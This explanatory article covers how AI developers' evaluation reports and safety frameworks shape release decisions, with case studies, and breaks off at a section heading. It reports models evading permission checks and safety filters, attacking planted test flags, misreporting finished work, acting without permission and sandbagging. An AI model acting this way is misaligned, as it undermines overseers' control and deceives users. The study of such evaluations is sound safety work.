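# How evaluation reports written before deployment inform decisions to release AI models

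## What is a pre-deployment evaluation report?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, or an outside body working with the developer, runs on an AI model before putting it into use. An evaluation report is any document that gives the results of such tests and the conclusions drawn from them. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and operate computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three leading developers, publish a report with most major releases and call it a system card or a model card.

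Developers need the tests because a model's abilities come from training instead of being programmed line by line, so they learn what it can do by trying it. A new model may be better than the last one at chemistry, or more likely to claim that it finished work it never did, without anyone having intended either change.

### From training to general release

During pretraining, a model learns from public web pages, private datasets and text that other models generated. During post-training, the developer uses further examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Engineers save copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints or snapshots, which testers can treat like a finished model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, the company generally tests several snapshots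 during training. It then judges the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots.

"Pre-deployment" usually means before public release, but a developer's employees often start using a model before then. This internal deployment carries its own risks, because a capable model with access to the developer's systems can do damage there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it more widely available to employees as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new safeguards.

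That internal use also produces evidence. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

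Outside testers tend to get access to a model shortly before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

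A developer with worrying test results can limit a model's release instead of launching it fully or cancelling it. In a limited release, only selected users get the model or certain abilities; in a general release, anyone can sign up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced a limited preview in June 2026 for a small group of partners, with general availability to follow within weeks. The US government had requested the limited preview after OpenAI showed it the models' capabilities. A limited release can also be ongoing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that do beneficial work in those fields and apply for access.

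### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions, many with images, about practical work with viruses. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on it in Anthropic's tests, while the experts who set the human baseline averaged 22%. People worry that a model could help someone through the long, failure-prone work of making a weapon, and an exam measures that only indirectly. Anthropic therefore also had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. Reviewers found errors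 of scale by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. The ratings are few and vary widely, but they are probably a better measure of the danger than the test score because they reflect mistakes that a multiple-choice test would miss.

Any capability score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. If elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's limits. For example, a model that refuses a virology question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic therefore tests a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and gives it web search, research tools and extra time to reason. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. SecureBio left refused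 questions out of its scores on knowledge tests, and also tested a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards and that OpenAI never released.

The checkpoint the testers used also matters, and readers have to look it up for each test. In Anthropic's biology tests, participants in the human-run exercises generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which the company considers representative, while the automated tests on novel weapons used the final version. Yet according to the summary two pages earlier, all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot.

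An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing an office task meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, which it should respect. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without additional controls that would plausibly stop many of these attempts in practice. OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have been trained on it.

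A single test can sometimes measure both capability (what a model is able to do) and alignment (what it is inclined to do). OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and planted a second, easier flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. These attack rates measure alignment. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which measures its capability.

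A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring prevent harm. For example, SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the screening that companies that make DNA to order use to catch dangerous sequences. The model was trained to refuse such requests, and classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, added a second layer of protection. With the biological classifiers off, the first variant SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models at the same stage had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had blocked everything from the start, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem. The weak refusals still mattered because attackers can sometimes trick classifiers and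 developers switch them off for some trusted customers.

### Four kinds of document

The people who approve a launch work from internal reports. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on the most severe risks, staff write up a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards for a Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. Outsiders rarely see these reports and have to use public reports to infer what the decision makers knew.

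The system card is the public report, which the developer writes and normally issues with the model. The developer can change it after release. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. The card may also be only part of the public record. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together and uses each system card to explain what the new model changes, so the card alone doesn't give the full argument behind the update.

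Outside evaluators write their own reports for the developer and sometimes publish them later. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2, 2026, about two weeks after the release. Developers also include outside findings in their cards. OpenAI's card for Astra has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory.

The fourth kind is a confidential report to a government. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each model the code covers. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for US officials served a similar purpose, though a briefing does not have to include a written report.

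Developers use these names more loosely than this sorting suggests, and most put everything into one document and choose a label. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) argues for a stricter usage, in which a model card describes a model, a system card describes the whole product built around it, and an evaluation report documents one particular inquiry. Otherwise, readers may mistake evidence about a model for evidence about the product, or the reverse. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a product in which a router passed each request to one of several models, but OpenAI's main tests covered particular models within it.

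### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were much shorter when they were first proposed. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a short document giving its intended uses, limitations and measured performance. They wanted the results broken down by group, such as age, race or sex, so that users could see for whom the model worked badly. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The cards were meant for people deciding whether a model suited a particular job.

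By March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, evaluation reports had expanded to cover what a general-purpose model might do if misused or acting on its own. OpenAI described how outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk had probed the model. It also reported that in preliminary tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, the model was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

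Two months later Toby Shevlane and colleagues, from several AI developers, universities and research groups, explained the purpose of such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They called for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of alignment, and said the results should inform four kinds of decision: whether and how developers continue training a model that shows warning signs, whether and how they deploy it, what they tell the public and governments, and how strongly they protect the model against theft. They addressed companies deciding whether to build and release a model, while Mitchell and colleagues had written mainly for people choosing one. Present-day system cards try to serve both groups.

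The cards have grown accordingly. In *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a training exercise for software testers, Workroom Productions counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations, has more than 200, including tests of honesty and evasion, the model's responses to an irritatingly repetitive prompt and an analysis by a psychologist. The comparison slightly overstates the growth, since the Claude 3.5 document was an addendum to a longer card for Claude 3. Even so, few people can now read a whole card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for the November successor to Mythos 5.1, concentrates on what is new.

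### Inside one card

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is typical of recent ones. It has a four-page summary and a short introduction, followed by seven parts.

| Part and approximate length | Question | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations, 31 pages | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe, through weapons, runaway AI research or its own misbehaviour? | It could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel one |
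| Cyber, 14 pages | How well can it find and exploit software flaws, and do the safeguards hold? | Strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Safeguards and harmlessness, 18 pages | How does it handle harmful requests, vulnerable users and political topics? | Somewhat more bad responses to single harmful requests than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety, 13 pages | When it acts on a computer, can people misuse it or hijack it with hidden instructions? | Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of hidden instructions |
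| Alignment assessment, 49 pages | Does it deceive, overstep or evade oversight? | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 overall, better than Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare, 27 pages | Does it show signs of preferences or distress that might matter morally? | Mildly positive about its circumstances, while doubting its own self-reports |
| Capabilities, 40 pages | How useful is it? | Better than its predecessors on most tests |

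OpenAI covers much of the same ground in a different order. The Astra card's assessment of catastrophic capabilities begins on page 71, after chapters on everyday safety, health, factual errors, alignment and "monitorability", meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) moves that assessment near the front, directly after the chapter on internal deployment.

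Many of the results Anthropic reports in these parts are comparisons with other models, such as "better than Mythos 5" or "slightly worse than Opus 5". These comparisons show whether models are getting better or worse, but not whether the model is safe enough. Some tests don't give a clear answer either. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within a range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in November that the next model, Mythos 5.2, remained below the threshold for novel biological weapons, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have put it above the threshold.

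## How does a developer get from test results to a release decision?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs and sets out who decides whether to release it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR later counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the 2026 revisions.

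The frameworks deal only with catastrophes. OpenAI's covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that gives poor health advice may not cross any threshold, so its developer has to decide some other way whether to release it.

### The steps

A developer starts by defining a capability threshold, usually in terms of what someone could do with the model's help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field, and measures the model's help against what that person could do with the tools available in 2021.

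Staff then test the model and judge whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, or if they can't tell, they check whether the safeguards are good enough, with tests of refusals and filters like those SecureBio ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. They write up their findings, colleagues look for weaknesses in them, and senior executives decide whether to release, limit, delay or cancel the model. The company then publishes some version of the evidence.

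In practice people go back and forth between these steps. Before anyone decides whether to release the model, reviewers may ask for more tests, or engineers may fix a weak safeguard and retest it.

Much depends on judgement, because a threshold describes something that might happen in the world while a test produces a score, so someone has to decide which tests stand in for the dangerous ability and what score would be worrying. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic used to specify its tests beforehand but stopped in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It began requiring staff to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold. That is probably a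 better way to find out the truth, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company has changed its standard.

### Ruling out a threshold

Suppose a developer has 50 tasks that normally require an expert, and sets its threshold at a 20% success rate on such tasks. The model solves 6, or 12%. With so few tasks, luck could have affected the result a lot, so the developer needs to know how high the model's true success rate could plausibly be.

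One standard answer is the Wilson interval, a margin of error for percentages. Its 95% upper bound is the highest true rate *p* that would leave the observed share *s*, from *n* tasks, within 1.96 standard errors. It is the larger solution of this equation:

(*s* − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

With *s* = 0.12 and *n* = 50, the true rate could plausibly be about 24%, so the developer can't rule out that it reaches the threshold.

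Suppose the developer adds 150 tasks, and the model solves 24 of the 200. The share is still 12%, but the upper bound falls to about 17%, so the developer can rule out a true rate at or above the threshold. With only 50 tasks, the model would have had to solve four or fewer for the developer to rule that out. A model with a true rate of 12% would do so only about a quarter of the time, so a short test will usually fail to clear it even though its true rate is below the threshold.

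These calculations assume that the measured success rate is the best the model can do. If better prompts, tools or further training could raise that rate by half, the 17% bound becomes about 26% and the conclusion reverses. (Raising the score first, to 36 of 200, gives a bound of 24%, which is also too high.) A relative improvement of about 16% would be enough to push the bound past the threshold. Adding tasks is a poor remedy, because the developer would need roughly 2,500 of them, with the same 12% success rate, to keep the bound below the threshold after a 50% improvement. Doing the elicitation properly and testing again would probably take less work.

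The formula also treats each task as an independent sample of the work that matters. If the 200 tasks are small variations on twenty problems, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The statistics also can't show that 20% was the right threshold.

Anthropic's original policy included numerical rules, such as a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) says it dropped the buffer in October 2024 because its techniques couldn't predict with confidence how much room a given result left before the threshold. It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a badly understated result was low. Its current approach is to match the effort an attacker would make and to estimate informally how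 much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities. OpenAI also requires testers to find a way around "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

A developer that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold still doesn't know whether it has. The developer can gather more evidence, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold, and more testing later convinced the company that it had.

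Some thresholds are hard to express as a percentage. Anthropic has struggled most with the one for automated AI research, which concerns whether a model could take over or greatly speed up the work of the company's own researchers. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on that judgement alone.

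Outsiders with good access can still disagree with such a judgement. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. The two organisations agreed about the danger but differed over the threshold, which suggests that a company shouldn't base a release decision entirely on whether a model is just above or just below it.

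### OpenAI: two levels and an advisory group

OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, has three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a category only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way or at the same scale with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

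Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by letting criminals run more cyberattacks, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to speed up research so much that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

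A High result creates different duties in different categories:

| Category | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the framework's strictest rule, but OpenAI writes the standard itself, so the halt lasts only until the company has decided which measures it considers sufficient. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical designation, in cybersecurity, and the stronger safeguards the model would need for release.

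OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the staff's reports on capabilities and safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's leadership then makes the decision and can reject the group's advice. A safety committee of the board oversees the process. Accounts differ on who does the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

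OpenAI has the most discretion in deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, praised the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that OpenAI had mostly left out how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because two careful readers could look at the same filter, with the same few known ways around it, and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

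The 2025 revision also changed which dangers OpenAI tracks. The company removed persuasion from the framework, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. It also split "model autonomy" into three categories. It tracks self-improvement, and it left long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help for further research. OpenAI made these changes before any of its models had come near a Critical threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it now needed a broader approach and would change the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a full rewrite in progress.

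### Anthropic: risk reports and fewer promises to stop

Anthropic began with a much firmer rule. In the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. The May 2025 version still had a clear test for release. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place.

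In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone. The policy still sets thresholds in four areas: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For known weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include classifiers, vetting of users who get exemptions, and security against theft. For automated research, its own plans include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic goes much further in its recommendation for the industry, which is that a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to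 cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's definition of automated research shows how hard it is to write a threshold that people can apply. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles, provided that the doubling plausibly owes a lot to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were flat or slowing, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that such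 a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This fits the company's concern about runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large part of the research before the threshold counts as crossed.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. In each risk report, the company must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

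Anthropic's own experts draft the report. Other staff criticise it, usually along with some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally after they have made the decision. At least 200 employees see the complete report and can complain anonymously if they think the company has broken the policy.

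Outside review is required only if a report covers a model over the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

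The policy therefore places much stronger obligations on Anthropic to assess, explain and publish than to stop. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still expected the policy to influence Anthropic, but saw flexibility as its basic principle. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and said so more clearly in an April 2026 revision. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

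### Google DeepMind: approval of a safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional protections. Google's main rule, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, is that an internal governance body must review and approve a safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before a broad release. In principle this is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group, whose advice executives can reject. But Google's body is also internal, and it has to decide for itself how strong the argument must be.

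Google has widened the framework over time. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version, which added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The latest version, 3.1, came out in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes new capability levels called TCLs, a tougher security standard, and a merger of the sections on misalignment and AI research. The commentator thought these changes improved the framework overall, but found a new section on governance thin and thought too much still depended on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

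### What if a rival releases without safeguards?

All three frameworks raise the problem of a developer that spends months on safeguards while a competitor releases a similar model without them. OpenAI's has the most explicit clause, which allows the company to lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

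Anthropic has built the same concern into its policy by making both of its promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak protections or if Anthropic can't tell how good they are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so this may be the usual case.

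Anthropic must meet extra requirements when it defends a decision by pointing to the risks that other companies already create. If it also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, its risk report must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report, which they would normally only be told about.

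ConductAtlas describes a milder position at Google, which acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too.

The argument for these clauses is that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If criminals can already get unrestricted help from one company's model, they lose little when a second company blocks the same requests. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. A company might also break an unconditional promise to stop if it came under pressure, and it may be better to say so beforehand.

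The main objection is that the clauses help to create the race they are meant to deal with. Each company can point to another's weak safeguards, and each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but the rival may have no protections. Comparing a model with a rival's can also understate the risk, because a second unprotected model may be cheaper or better at the dangerous task, and several companies could each add a "small" risk that is large in total. The company making the judgement also gains from a lenient answer. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report on the clause, linked it to growing commercial pressure to deploy models quickly.

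There is a good case for some flexibility in the standard when the dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. The case is much weaker when a company only expects a rival to release something soon, so OpenAI's wording is better because it requires that the release has already happened. Publicly acknowledging a change to the standard is also very important, because outsiders would not otherwise know about it.

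### Safety cases

A threshold test compares a measurement with a cut-off, and its result can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that releasing a model to the public won't make a biological attack significantly more likely. It then divides that claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. If the model solves almost none of the relevant tasks, the argument may be short, because it doesn't much matter whether the filters work if the model can't help with an attack.

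As models improve, that short argument stops working and developers need others. For the risk of sabotage, Anthropic expects early cases to rely heavily on what models are unable to do. Later cases would combine ability tests with monitoring, limits on a model's access and evidence about its tendencies. In the worked example, a developer with an upper bound of 26% cannot rely on a threshold result, but it might still make a convincing case for release by showing that its safeguards stop the relevant attacks.

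The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. It consists of eight numbered claims, including that models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered the right threats. The third claim is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". It rests on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

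Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they could fail independently. It is less convincing if one mistake could undermine several at once, as might happen if a model learned to recognise tests and behaved well in all of them. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations. A reader of a safety case can see where such a problem would weaken the argument, which is hard to see from a score alone.

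The disadvantage is that it is hard to say when an argument has failed. A model either scores under 20% or it doesn't, but a company that wants to release a model can usually find another consideration in its favour. Anthropic abandoned lists of required controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It recognises that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says that independent bodies should ideally judge. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal, and doubts whether developers can soon make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

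### Releases that nobody can undo

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers training produced), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Users can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer can't see what they do, ban them or withdraw their copies.

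Anthropic and OpenAI treat the theft of model weights as a danger in itself. For models that could help to create novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights even against well-funded attackers. An open-weight release gives everyone the weights, so a developer considering one can't rely on classifiers or account monitoring in its safety case. In SecureBio's tests, classifiers made up for weak refusals, but people running their own copy of a model would not have to get past such a second layer.

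The standard for ruling out a threshold should be stricter as well. A developer that hosts the model that solved 24 of 200 tasks might reasonably release it based on the 17% bound, watch how people use it, and add restrictions if somebody finds a way to raise its success rate by half. With open weights, the developer couldn't add those restrictions later, so it would have to allow for the 26% figure before release, along with any improvements people might find in the following years. It should also test a version that experts have retrained for the dangerous task, because some users will try the same thing.

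Releasing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model without the developer's permission. If an equally capable open model already exists, releasing another may add little danger. But a developer that relies on this comparison needs to be very sure of it, because it can't take the weights back if its own model turns out to be more dangerous than the existing one.

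## When have test results changed a release?

Test results, or doubts about them, played a visible part in at least six release decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026. The table lists the decisions by effect, from a cancellation to a launch that went ahead but OpenAI then had to reverse.

| Model | What the developer knew | What it did | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
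| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more unauthorised action than in the previous model | Cancelled the launch on September 28, 2026 | A statement and an interview |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical ability in cybersecurity, first suspected and then confirmed | Slowed development from August 7, released it on September 3, 2026 with stronger safeguards | Three posts in August and September, then a system card on release day |
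| Claude Mythos Preview | A jump in the ability to exploit software flaws | Gave it only to selected organisations from April 2026 | A system card at the announcement |
| Claude Opus 4 | A weapons threshold it could no longer rule out | Released it on May 22, 2025 under stricter safeguards | A system card and a report on the safeguards on release day |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Its tests were unfinished | Postponed it in July 2025, released it on August 5 | A model card and a paper on worst-case misuse at release |
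| GPT-4o update | Good scores, but some uneasy testers | Released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, began withdrawing it on April 28 | Two explanations afterwards |

### Cancelled: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but dropped the launch. Zeff (2026) broke the news in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than four weeks earlier. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

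The improvement and the failures may have had the same source, because a model that learns to get past obstacles may also get past the ones that people put there on purpose. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong) adds in *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones. Jain described a trade-off in which keeping a model within its authority can make it too passive when it meets resistance.

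Journalists described the decision differently. Beaumont called it a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought a later release was still possible. Bao resolves most of the disagreement by reporting that OpenAI would not release that version but would train the same base model further and use the result as a foundation for later GPT-6 models. OpenAI also planned to check whether its training environments were rewarding the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, on November 17.

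Neither Beaumont nor Gangwar gives a score for GPT-6.1, the name of a test or the result the model would have needed. These details matter because its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was unusually good. OpenAI reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. GPT-6.1 could therefore have been twice as deceptive as Astra and still half as deceptive as Sol, which OpenAI had already released. In that case, OpenAI raised its standard over the summer. If GPT-6.1 was also worse than Sol, the decision to cancel it was much easier.

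It is also unclear which rule the model failed. Jain mentioned only OpenAI's general standards for safety and alignment, and deception isn't one of the three categories that the company's Preparedness Framework tracks. But if GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as its predecessor, it would have needed safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself, and a habit of exceeding its permissions could have counted against it under that requirement.

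### Delayed and given stronger safeguards: GPT-6 Astra

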